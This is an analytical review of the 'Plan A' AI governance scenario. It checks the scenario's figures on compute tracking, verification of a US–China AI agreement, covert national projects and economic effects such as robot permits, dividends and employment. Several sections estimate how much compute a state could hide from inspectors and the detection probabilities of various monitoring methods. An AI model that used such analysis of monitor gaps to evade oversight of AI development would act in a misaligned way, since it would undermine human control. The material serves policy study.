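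An agreement can reduce this discretion by deciding the consequences in advance. The Iran deal had a "snapback" clause, under which United Nations sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and Russia and China could not veto the result, though they refused to recognise it. Plan A could have a similar rule for a data centre whose monitors stop reporting. For example, after 48 hours without an explanation, the other side could switch off an equal amount of compute without having to prove bad faith. Engineers would want to know how often monitors fail by accident before they agreed to 48 hours.

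The terms for leaving an agreement need the same care. New START allowed either party to withdraw on three months' notice, which was reasonable for missiles that take years to build. If Plan A collapsed in 2033 with its data centres intact, going from automated research to superintelligence might take about five weeks. A country that gave three months' notice and kept its chips running could therefore reach superintelligence before it had formally left the agreement. The departing country would have to switch off its chips, with the other side's inspectors watching, before any notice period began.

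## Specifying how compute would be tracked

A rule that makes a departing country switch off its chips works only if the other side knows how many chips it has. Plan A's authors give precise-looking figures for this. A reviewer can test them as an auditor tests a warehouse's books, by checking that they balance:

existing stock + production − retirements = declared + traced + unaccounted compute

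The compute that should exist on a given date has three parts. Declared compute is what owners have reported and opened to inspectors, traced compute is what investigators have located by other means, and the rest is unaccounted for. All four quantities need the same date and unit, and each needs an error range.

| Term | Evidence | Main source of error | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stock | Chip sales, company accounts, public databases | Many published counts are estimates or announcements | Chip designers and auditors |
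| Production | Factory output | Faulty chips; conversion to H100-equivalents | Inspectors at the factories |
| Retirements | Scrap and destruction records | Patchy records | Inspectors who watch the destruction |
| Declared | Site inspections, power meters | What the chips did between visits | The other side's inspectors |
| Traced | Customer, trade and procurement records; satellite images | The number and type of chips inside a building | Customs officers, intelligence agencies, independent researchers |
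| Unaccounted | Subtraction | Every error above | Nobody directly |

### How good the evidence is

Production is the easiest term to check because very few factories make advanced chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. China's output is small by comparison. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output at roughly 4 per cent of Nvidia's, the same figure as in Anthropic's essay.

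The existing stock is less certain. In the State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), only the counts for national supercomputers are exact, and the figures for companies and government projects are estimates or announced plans. Converting chips to H100-equivalents adds another error. Analysts divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by an H100's, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that this number alone doesn't capture how useful a chip is. Confusing the number of chips with the number of H100-equivalents can also cause a large error. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers took 280,000 chips into China in 2025, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 70 per cent more.

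Retired chips would matter even though the total stock is growing fast. Recent estimates imply that the world had about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If it has 200 million at the start of 2029, as Plan A assumes, those old chips would be about 3 per cent of the total, which is more than Plan A predicts a covert project would have. Inspectors would therefore want to see old chips destroyed.

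Satellite images help to trace compute, but they show buildings and not the chips inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, from images of its cooling equipment, company statements and the types of chip available. It infers from turning cooling fans and parked cars that one building was running by May 2026. Its estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents also relies on a report that about 76 per cent of the racks in the area were occupied. If every rack were full, the figure would be about 107,000. The estimate doubled between June and August 2026, when another building opened, so any figure for this site needs a date.

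Trade and procurement records can be much more exact, but they cover less. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Epoch AI's central estimate of the total compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

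Epoch AI estimated that total in two ways. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer, so estimates made at each end ought to agree. Indictments and press investigations of diverted shipments gave a median of about 530,000, and evidence about sellers in China gave about 700,000. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, but gives the plausible range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. Plan A could likewise make two estimates for a covert project, one from missing chips and one from the electricity the project would use.

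The unaccounted term matters most, and it includes the errors in all the other terms. If the world's stock is 200 million and inspectors know it to within 5 per cent, they could be wrong by 10 million, several times what Plan A expects China to hide. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. In 2003 Japan disclosed that the accounts of its Tokai reprocessing plant were 206 kilograms of plutonium short, about 3 per cent of all the plutonium the plant had separated. Better calculations soon cut the gap to 59 kilograms.

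Subtracting one world total from another will therefore not reveal a covert project of plausible size. Inspectors have to track individual chips from the factory to a building and use the totals only to catch large mistakes.

### Thresholds for declaring compute

A scenario also has to say who must declare their compute. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, says the computation used in training can be measured either from the hardware or from the model's parameters. Measuring from the hardware suits an international agreement better, because inspectors can count chips without seeing the model.

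The declaration threshold has to match whatever the agreement limits. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 1,000 H100s would take about two weeks to do 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Most verification proposals deal with thousands of chips working for months. Five thousand H100s working at the same rate for three months would do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, 30 times MIRI's limit. A threshold that suits Plan A could therefore be much too high for a stricter agreement.

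The account needs a separate line for sites below the threshold. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that a country could declare. The other 1 per cent would be 2 million H100-equivalents in 2029. These chips could be legal, but without their own line they will look like a covert project.

The rule must also specify whether the owner or the user of the chips declares them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and that one decision about how to attribute shared compute can change the estimate for a developer by 10 to 25 per cent. Without a clear rule, the account could count chips twice because both parties declare them, or omit chips because each party expects the other to declare them.

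Compute tracking can leave out phones and laptops for now. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Nobody could organise that secretly. Plan A would reconsider the exemption if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s. The claim table should therefore give the exemption a review date.

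### Two goals and six approaches

To verify compliance, inspectors must confirm both that declared compute is doing only what the agreement allows and that no large undeclared use exists. A country could follow the rules at every declared site while using a large amount of undeclared compute elsewhere.

States could use six largely independent approaches. The first three rely on equipment and the others on people.

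| Approach | What it needs | Readiness at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips, which report what a chip is running or where it is | Hardware that resists tampering by a government | Early forms exist but need to be much more secure |
| Network taps, which record the data entering and leaving a rack of chips | Recorders that both sides trust, and a way to check samples | Small pilots |
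| Sensors that measure power use and other physical signals | A reliable link between the signals and the type of work | Research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Safe channels, and protection from the informant's own government | Possible now in some countries |
| Interviews with staff | Agreed access to engineers and managers | Mainly a matter of negotiation |
| Intelligence work | Satellites, records and human sources | In use now |

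With network taps, inspectors could reach the first goal without checking every computation. Suppose the inspectors' own computer has 1 per cent of a data centre's capacity and runs the work a tenth as efficiently. It can repeat one computation in every thousand and compare the result with what the tap recorded. If 1,000 computations differed from what the owner had declared, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. With 5,000, it is over 99 per cent. A large training run would involve far more than 5,000 computations, as long as the agreement limits the size of each one.

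The method requires machines that give the same answer every time they repeat a calculation, which reduces their speed by about 5 per cent, according to one AI company. Inspectors would also need a reliable way to tell from a program whether it trains a model or only runs one, and researchers have not agreed on how to do this.

Using several approaches together makes cheating riskier. If each of the six had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 95 per cent. But a site that inspectors don't know about will have no taps or sensors. If only the three approaches that rely on people worked there, the chance would be 78 per cent. It would be lower in a country where fear of punishment silenced both whistleblowers and interviewees. The claim table therefore needs a separate probability of detection for each goal,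 because a single figure for the whole system would hide this difference.

### Reconciling Plan A's figures

Plan A's estimates of hidden compute come from several sources and don't obviously agree. One author gave the figures of 200 million and 500,000 in a reply to a reader. The range comes from the supplement on covert projects, which estimates how much compute a competent Chinese project that began a year before the deal could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The table expresses each figure as a number of units and as a share of 200 million H100-equivalents.

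| Figure | Origin | Share | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, start of 2029 | Author's reply | 100% | 200 million |
| Stock used for AI research | Author's reply | About 50% | 100 million |
| Chips that investigators can locate | Alexander | 98.5% | 197 million |
| Chips that they can't locate | Remainder | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Diversion, low end of 80% interval | Supplement | 0.1% | 200,000 |
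| Diversion, high end of 80% interval | Supplement | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Median diversion, given in units | Supplement, as cited by a reader | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Median diversion, given as a share | A co-author's later post | 0.5% | 1 million |
| Covert project in one branch | Author's reply | 0.25% | 500,000 |

Alexander treats the missing 1.5 per cent as the most that China could hide. That figure is probably the supplement's 1.4 per cent, rounded up. If so, locating 98.5 per cent is close to a worst case, and in the median estimate investigators would locate more than 99 per cent. The 99 per cent in Rodriguez and Cox is the share of compute in large data centres, not the share that investigators would locate.

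The two medians may differ because they refer to different dates. The co-author's post, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, puts the median at roughly 0.5 per cent of world compute. If that share is 1.5 million units, the world's stock would be 300 million. The supplement measures diversion at the start of the deal, sometime in 2029, and the stock could grow from 200 to 300 million in four to seven months. The authors may also have revised the estimate between the two statements. They could settle this by giving the date and world total used for each median.

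The 500,000 figure is harder to explain. One author told a reader that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection", so the 500,000 may be what is left after investigators find some of the chips. It may also describe a project smaller than the median, since it is well inside the interval. The explanation matters because the author used the 500,000 to argue that a covert project would be slow.

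Alexander also writes that the United States could be confident of seeing at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips, but that estimate is for the world's chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 9 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. With the same share in 2029, it would have 18 million H100-equivalents. Hiding 1.5 million of them would conceal 8 per cent of China's total, and hiding 3 million would conceal 17 per cent. The error is in Alexander's summary and doesn't affect the plan, but it could mislead a senator deciding whether to trust the inspections.

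Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips provides an outside check on Plan A's range. The estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, well above the range, but would be only 0.33 per cent of the stock in 2029, which is within it. For the total to be as low as 200,000, investigators would have to find about 70 per cent of the chips already smuggled, even if China diverted no more. If the smuggled stock instead grew as fast as the world's, it would reach 6 million H100-equivalents by 2029, four times the supplement's median.

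Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from a future agreement, since many are presumably in ordinary commercial data centres that China could declare. The supplement also assumes that American enforcement is competent. Both are reasonable explanations for the gap, but they are separate claims.

### Testing the 200 million

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To reach 200 million three years later, the stock would have to grow about 2.1-fold a year. It has been growing faster than that. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would give nearly 800 million by then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If annual sales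 kept growing at that rate, the stock would be about 400 million by then.

Plan A's baseline therefore assumes a slowdown, with sales growing by about 85 per cent a year instead of 150 per cent. That is plausible, because chip factories and power supplies take years to build. But if the baseline should be twice as large and the diversion percentages are right, the median covert stock would also be twice as large. The supplement should give its diversion estimate for at least two baselines.

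Horinger is too small to test a world total of 200 million H100-equivalents, since its 81,000 are only 0.04 per cent of that. It is more useful for judging the size of a covert project. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would be about six times the size of Horinger, and one with 1.5 million would be 18 or 19 times the size. At Horinger's rate of about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the larger project would need over 3 gigawatts for its computers alone. American chips would need less power.

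*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the Horinger site at roughly 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 would therefore have about 1.2 million units, so the supplement's median project would have more compute than any single data centre had in November 2026. This supports the view that investigators would probably notice a project of that size eventually. The supplement should also explain, with numbers and detection rates, how so much hardware could go missing in the first place.

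### What a covert project could achieve

Alexander reports that a country with the hidden 1.5 per cent would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The author who replied to the reader was describing a project with a sixth as much compute. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, six times the compute makes research about 2.4 times faster. If the decade refers to the larger amount of compute, the smaller project would need about 24 years. If it refers to the smaller amount, a country with the larger amount could finish in a little over four years, well before the 2040 handover. The claim table should specify which amount the decade refers to.

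Public research would help a covert project too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that 38 per cent of all progress would leak in usable form if companies published their training code and algorithms, as Plan A proposes. Showing the details only to isolated auditors would cut this to 24 per cent, and nearly complete secrecy to 7 per cent.

For the open version, the published table mislabels 67 per cent as the share of algorithmic progress "defended", when it must be the share that leaks. The calculation gives equal weight to algorithms and training compute, and 10 per cent of the finished models leak. Half of 67 plus half of 10 gives a total of 38.5 per cent, whereas the total would be about 22 per cent if 67 per cent were defended. The error could lead a reader to think that openness protects secrets better than secrecy does.

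The post puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the parties' hand, at about 20 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Kokotajlo's view, that a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace, is much more confident. The post also says that the chance of an attempt at a large covert project may be low. If that chance is 40 per cent, an overall risk of 20 per cent means that half of attempts succeed. The scenario should give the two probabilities separately, because inspections might deter attempts or catch them, and a reviewer would look for different evidence of each.

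### What has to be ready by 2029

Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to prepare. Friedman objects that even three years is too short for the whole system. Researchers have been working on verification since 2020, and on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. But most of the equipment is still at an early stage.

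| What the plan needs | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Records of who buys and holds AI chips | American rules since January 2026, but no register shared with China |
| Network taps, with repeated samples | A pilot on one rack |
| Proof that a machine's memory is empty | In an early trial, one rack took about 24 hours and the wipe was incomplete |
| Chips that report their location | Need better protection against tampering |
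| A secure way for either country to halt the chips | Not ready; cruder switches would have to do at first |
| Data centres secure against cyber-attack | No standard agreed between the two countries |

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot of taps and repeated computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and separate work on power analysis and memory wipes. It also describes a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing, which has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan, and publishes the results, including the failures. A reviewer should give more weight to a monitor that has survived such a test than to one that only its maker has demonstrated.

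Past inspection systems took from months to decades to build. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in July 1988, seven months after their leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. That same year, the two countries measured each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, about nine months after agreeing to it. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and inspections began in mid-1997. The monitoring network for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty is still unfinished.

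The fast cases used simple methods at a small number of known sites. Plan A could have something similar by 2029, with visits to the largest data centres, a register of chips and physical limits on the connections between racks. Friedman is probably right about the rest, because nobody has yet shown that taps and repeated computations work across even one large data centre. The plan needs them to work in data centres across two countries that will be trying to find faults in each other's equipment. A scenario could allow for this by listing what inspectors can confirm in the first year of the deal and what each government has to take on trust until better equipment arrives.

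A register would be more useful the earlier it began, because most of the chips that will exist in 2029 haven't been made yet. On Plan A's baseline, a register that began in January 2027 would cover about three quarters of the stock of chips at the start of 2029, while one that began in January 2028 would cover only about half. Either the US or China could start one without a treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department track American chip sales and that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

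The task also becomes harder after 2029. To rule out a hidden stock of 1.5 million units in a world with 200 million, inspectors must account for 99.25 per cent of the compute. In the story, the world has 60 billion units by 2034, so ruling out the same stock would mean accounting for 99.9975 per cent. Because that stock would by then be a much smaller share of the total, the story should specify whether inspectors must still rule out 1.5 million hidden units or only a hidden stock of 0.75 per cent.

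### The cost to privacy

Scenario writers should list the loss of privacy among a policy's effects and specify who bears it. Some critics called Plan A's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia". Alexander replied by comparing them to American rules for drugs such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. He guesses that the chip rules would raise chip prices by a few per cent and move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for burdensome regulation. He first guessed the 75th percentile, while a chip expert guessed the 95th.

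The comparison is fair for factories and data-centre owners, but not for an AI service's users, because pharmacy inspectors don't read patients' private letters. If an AI service handled a billion requests a day and inspectors reran one in every thousand, their computer would process a million user requests a day. Some of those requests would contain medical or legal secrets, and the inspectors might work for a foreign government.

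Plan A also states that consumer AI services won't retain data. But somebody has to keep each request at least until the inspectors have chosen their sample, so the scenario should specify for how long. The company could repeat the computation on its own machines so that inspectors don't see the requests, but they would then have less reason to trust the result. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, would protect users better. In one researcher's small experiments, producing such a proof took over a million times as long as the computation, which might still be practical if inspectors asked for very few proofs.

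Employees would lose some privacy too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, opposes surveillance of researchers as a way to stop leaks. But another author is confident that there would be no covert project by 2040, partly because lie detectors would have improved. The scenario doesn't have to defend their use, but it should specify who would have to take a lie detector test and what would happen to an engineer who refused.

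A usable entry in the claim table might state that inspectors repeat one request in a thousand on a machine with no outside connection, that they delete the data within 24 hours, and that police and intelligence agencies have no access. Privacy lawyers could then check whether existing law allows this, and engineers could check whether 24 hours is long enough.

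## Specifying effects on companies, jobs and growth

Plan A's limits on compute and research would change what companies build, whom they employ and how much governments can collect from them. To work out these effects, a writer can trace one rule at a time, from the firm that must obey it to the people who end up paying for it. At each step, the writer asks who loses and how they would respond.

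### Following one rule through an industry

Under Plan A's most important economic rule, the countries in the deal let production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year in 2032. They also confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor. A company needs a permit for each robot. The American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots, and because buyers want many more, a permit costs about $200,000.

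Suppose a robot costs $30,000 to make, and the last buyer under the cap would pay $230,000 for it. Whoever controls the permits collects the $200,000 difference. If the government auctions the permits, the difference becomes public revenue. If it gives them free to companies that already own robots, those companies keep the difference, much as European power companies made windfall profits from free carbon permits after 2005. If one manufacturer makes most of the robots, it can raise its price and take part of the difference. The scenario therefore has to specify how companies get permits, because the government's revenue depends on it.

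| Who | What Plan A's rules do to them | What they would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Make them publish their methods, which rivals can copy | Cut research, write less down, sue for compensation |
| Chip and robot makers | Limit sales to fewer units than buyers want | Raise prices, lobby for a higher cap |
| Cloud providers | Make the chips they already own scarcer | Support a tight cap, ask for free permits |
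| Companies that use AI | Raise the price of AI and robots | Keep some human staff, or move to a zone with spare permits |
| Workers | Protect some jobs while permits are expensive | Campaign for a lower cap |
| Governments | Bring in fees | Come to depend on the fees |

Cloud providers and workers would both want a low cap, while chip makers and most companies that use AI would want a high one.

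The cap matters even more for revenue because Plan A also spreads AI to dozens of companies. These companies would have the same published methods, so competition would push down the price of AI and leave little profit to tax. The cap makes compute and robots scarce, so the government can still raise revenue by charging for permits. A government that copied Plan A's openness but taxed AI profits instead of selling permits could raise far less.

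Those who lose from a rule may be rich enough to fight it. Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, proposed an "AI dividend" in April 2026. According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), political groups backed by the AI industry were already increasing their spending against him. Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, finds that politicians and AI executives agree on sharing the gains but disagree when they have to choose between cash, shares and jobs. An economist quoted by AEI, an American think tank, expects both skilled workers and owners of older machinery to resist, because neither group wants its assets to become worthless.

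The writer also has to compare the economy under the rule with the economy without it. In a model by RAND, an American research organisation, the economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster until 2045 if society embraces AI agents that act on their own, and not just AI tools. After 20 years, that makes the economy about twice as large as it would be with tools alone, so a ban on agents would be very expensive even if nobody's income fell. Plan A says that the world economy would grow faster without its limits, so the scenario should count the lost growth as a cost of the plan.

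### Do the totals add up?

An economist can check a scenario's totals without accepting the model behind them. Hamamoto gives the main figures for *AI 2040*, in 2025 dollars. Real GDP grows about 50 per cent in 2032. AIs and robots do about 20 per cent of all work by value in 2032 and about 85 per cent in 2035. The yearly dividend for each American adult rises from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035, and the income floor reaches $10 million in 2040. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the same dividend and 85 per cent share of work from the scenario.

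When the plan came out, Alexander gave different figures for the dividend, $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. He also wrote that the dividend follows the production of compute, but his dividend grew 64-fold in two years, when the cap would let compute grow only 16-fold. The current dividend grows 22-fold in three years, within the 64-fold growth the cap would allow, so the revision removed the contradiction. Anyone checking these figures should use the current text of the scenario.

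The United States has about 270 million adults, so the dividend costs about $12 trillion in 2032 and $270 trillion in 2035. The American government also pays an average of $1,200 to about 4 billion adults abroad in 2032, which adds almost $5 trillion. By 2035 the average payment abroad is $9,000, for a total of $36 trillion.

To compare these sums with GDP, an economist needs the growth rate for every year. American GDP was about $31 trillion in 2025. In the scenario, it grows by slightly over 80 per cent a year from 2033 to 2039, but no rate is given for 2030 or 2031. A footnote gives the growth of the world economy in the 2030s as "roughly 200x orders of magnitude", which a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement identified as a mistake for 200-fold. For the American economy to grow 200-fold as well, it would have to grow by about 48 per cent in both 2030 and 2031. If it grew by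 only 3 per cent in each of those years, it would end the decade about 97 times larger.

The table uses both possibilities. "Late boom" means 3 per cent growth until 2032, and "early boom" means 48 per cent growth in 2030 and 2031. In both, growth is 50 per cent in 2032 and 80 per cent after that. The last row assumes that work accounts for 60 per cent of GDP, about the share of American income that workers receive now.

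| Trillions of 2025 dollars | 2032, late boom | 2035, late boom | 2032, early boom | 2035, early boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American GDP | 56 | 324 | 114 | 665 |
| Dividend at home | 12 | 270 | 12 | 270 |
| Payments abroad | 5 | 36 | 5 | 36 |
| Both payments, share of GDP | 31% | 94% | 15% | 46% |
| Value of work done by AIs and robots | 7 | 165 | 14 | 339 |

If the boom comes late, the 2035 dividend payments would take nearly all of GDP, leaving almost nothing for new factories or the rest of government. The payments are conceivable if the boom comes early, though they would still be a larger share of GDP than the American government has ever spent. If the scenario listed each year's GDP in dollars beside the dividend, reviewers could check whether the payments are feasible.

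### Where the dividend comes from

The scenario funds the dividend from most of the fees on compute and robots. A fee of $200,000 a year on each of 80 million robots would raise $16 trillion, nearly enough for the payments at home and abroad. But all the work done by AIs and robots in 2032 is worth between $7 trillion and $14 trillion, and companies wouldn't keep paying more in fees than that work is worth.

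The fee is therefore more likely to be a single payment for each new robot. With production growing fourfold a year, about 60 million of the 80 million robots would be new, so the fees would total $12 trillion, before any fees on compute. Companies might pay that much at once because each robot would generate income for years. But they would still have to raise between 11 and 21 per cent of GDP for robot permits alone, compared with about 18 per cent of GDP for all private investment in the United States now.

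Single payments would also make the dividend fragile. If an accident persuaded the parties to freeze the number of robots, the government would have no new permits to sell, and 270 million adults could lose much of their income, giving them a strong reason to oppose the freeze. The claim table should therefore include the form of the fee, because it affects whether governments could slow down when safety required it.

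The permit price must also be consistent with the scenario's wages. If a robot worked 7,000 hours a year for five years, a $200,000 permit would add about $6 to the cost of each hour. If that robot could replace a warehouse worker who costs $20 an hour, buyers would bid the permit up to several times $200,000. Either the robots of 2032 are much less useful than people, or the permit price is too low.

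Comparing the dividend with a real proposal shows how large it is. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would put half of every large AI company into a public fund. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5 per cent return to pay every American about $1,000 a year, according to Fortune (2026). Those figures are consistent, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the country has about 340 million people. At the same return, paying every adult a $45,000 dividend would require a fund of $243 trillion.

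### Whether the growth is physically possible

An economy can't grow by half in a year unless somebody has already built the power stations, factories and machines. Of these requirements, electricity is the easiest to check. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, so the scenario's 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034 would need 42 terawatts at that rate, 12 times what the world's power stations now produce on average. Newer chips do more work with the same power. If their efficiency rose by 40 per cent a year from the H100's release in 2022, the need would fall to 0.7 terawatts, about a fifth of present output. At 20 per cent a year, it would be 4.7 terawatts, more than present output. The scenario's growth therefore depends on a claim about chip efficiency that engineers can assess now.

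We can do the same for robots by working backwards. If the American stock also quadrupled every year before 2032, it would be about 310,000 in 2028. American factories already have nearly 400,000 industrial robots, but most are arms bolted to an assembly line. The scenario depends on machines that can do many kinds of manual work, so it should specify which robots count.

Some of the economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build, and that businesses need time to adopt new tools. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues for faster growth on the grounds that an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, so the physical work would not have to wait for a separate breakthrough. That is a good answer to doubts about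 the robots' intelligence, but it doesn't shorten construction times. A writer can include a schedule showing when construction of each power station and factory has to begin.

### Keeping the definitions fixed

The meaning of "real 2025 dollars" depends on which prices a statistician uses. Suppose people spend $90 on housing and $10 on computing. Ten years later, computing costs a hundredth as much and they use 100 times more of it, while housing stays the same. The economy has grown nearly elevenfold at the old prices, from $100 to $1,090, but by 11 per cent at the new prices. Official statisticians update the prices every year, which here gives growth of about 58 per cent.

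The newsletter Import AI describes a paper by economists from Anthropic, the University of Virginia and the Bank of Canada, which puts the American AI economy at about $250 billion in 2025. After adjustment for quality, it was growing at roughly 2,600 per cent a year, yet this growth barely showed in GDP. Plan A's dividend may have the same problem. Alexander says that its dollar amounts allow for extreme deflation. According to a footnote in the scenario, manufactured goods will become very cheap and land more expensive, so a person with $1 million a year might still be unable to afford a house in San Francisco. If the dividend and GDP use different price indices, the ratio between them is meaningless.

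Plan A's 85 per cent figure means that AI does 85 per cent of the work by value, leaving people only 15 per cent. Benzinga describes this as AI reaching "a labor share of 85%", which could mislead readers because economists use "labour share" for the part of national income that goes to workers. A high labour share in that sense is good for workers.

A fall in the human share of work doesn't mean that people's work becomes less valuable in total. If that share falls from 80 to 15 per cent between 2032 and 2035, but the economy grows 5.8-fold and work as a whole keeps the same share of GDP, the total value of human work rises by about 9 per cent. With fewer people working, average pay could rise much more, but the scenario then has to explain why so many people stop working.

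### How many Americans would have jobs

Reports of the scenario's employment figures differ widely.

| Source | Figure | Description | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario's dashboard | 62% | Employment rate | 2027 |
| Dashboard, reported by Hamamoto | 52%, falling to 17% | Employment rate | 2033 to 2038 |
| Rodriguez and Cox's summary | 8% | Americans who still have jobs | 2036–37 |
| Rodriguez and Cox's introduction | 8% | Americans in paid work | Mid-2030s |
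| Pethokoukis, an economic policy writer, reported by Hamamoto | 12% | Employment rate | "End of the decade" |

The 80,000 Hours page for the same interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), repeats the 8 per cent figure, so it isn't independent confirmation.

An employment rate depends heavily on which population it covers. About 163 million Americans have jobs in 2026, which is 48 per cent of all residents and about 60 per cent of people aged 16 and over. Among people aged 15 to 64, about 72 per cent have jobs. The dashboard's 62 per cent for 2027 looks like the rate for people aged 16 and over.

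But the choice of population can't explain the whole gap. If 17 per cent of people aged 16 and over had jobs in 2038, that would be about 14 per cent of all Americans, still well above 8 per cent. The gap is wider in 2036–37, when a straight line between the dashboard's figures gives 24 to 31 per cent. The 8 per cent may come from another version or count only some jobs, such as full-time ones. It shouldn't be quoted beside the dashboard's figures until the authors explain which.

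Subtracting the employment rate from 100 per cent also doesn't give the unemployment rate. Official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so a country could have 17 per cent employment and very low unemployment. Hamamoto first reported criticism of "unemployment reaching 12%" and later corrected this to employment falling to about 12 per cent. At least one early reader of the scenario made a similar mistake.

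Many people might choose to stop working, since a couple would receive $90,000 from the dividend in 2032, more than the median American household earned in 2024. AEI similarly suggests that under extreme abundance, people might work only for high pay or for the sake of the work itself. The scenario should give separate figures for people who lose their jobs and people who leave them, since retraining could help only the first group.

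### Starting from 2026

A scenario's first years should be consistent with present data. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. In one scenario, the data centres under construction in 2028 cost twice the American military budget, or roughly $2 trillion. For the four companies to spend that much in 2028 alone, their investment would have to grow by 64 per cent a year after 2026, less than the 80 per cent growth planned for 2026. Some of their money goes abroad or to other equipment, but a data centre can take more than a year to build, so $2 trillion under construction requires less than $2 trillion of spending a year. On this evidence, the scenario's figure for 2028 is plausible.

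Reviewers can do a similar check starting from the $250 billion AI economy of 2025. In the late-boom column, the work of AIs and robots is worth about $7 trillion in 2032, which requires growth of 60 per cent a year from 2025. From 2032 to 2035 it would have to nearly triple every year. The two measures don't match exactly, but the comparison suggests that reviewers should spend most of their time on the years after 2032.

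Jobs have changed much less. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attribute the gap to workers companies never hired, and name AI only as a possible cause. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Don’t Panic* (2026), a sceptical review from a free-market think tank, stresses how hard it is to isolate AI's effect on total employment.

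Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, its effect would be about half a percentage point of the population aged 16 and over, while the scenario's rate falls by 10 points between 2027 and 2033. A useful conditional prediction would therefore give white-collar employment for 2027 and 2028, when the data could still affect what governments do.

### Could the economy really grow by half in a year?

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130 per cent of its previous peak. Measuring against the previous peak excludes a quick recovery from a disaster. Plan A's 50 per cent growth would easily qualify if the whole world grew that fast.

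Trammell and Korinek's review of the economic literature describes two ways AI could speed up growth. In an ordinary economy, a company that buys more machines eventually runs short of people to use them. If AI can replace those people, the company can spend its extra output on more AI workers, which produce still more output. AI could also speed up research and so improve itself. In most of the models they review, replacing people with AI also reduces workers' share of income.

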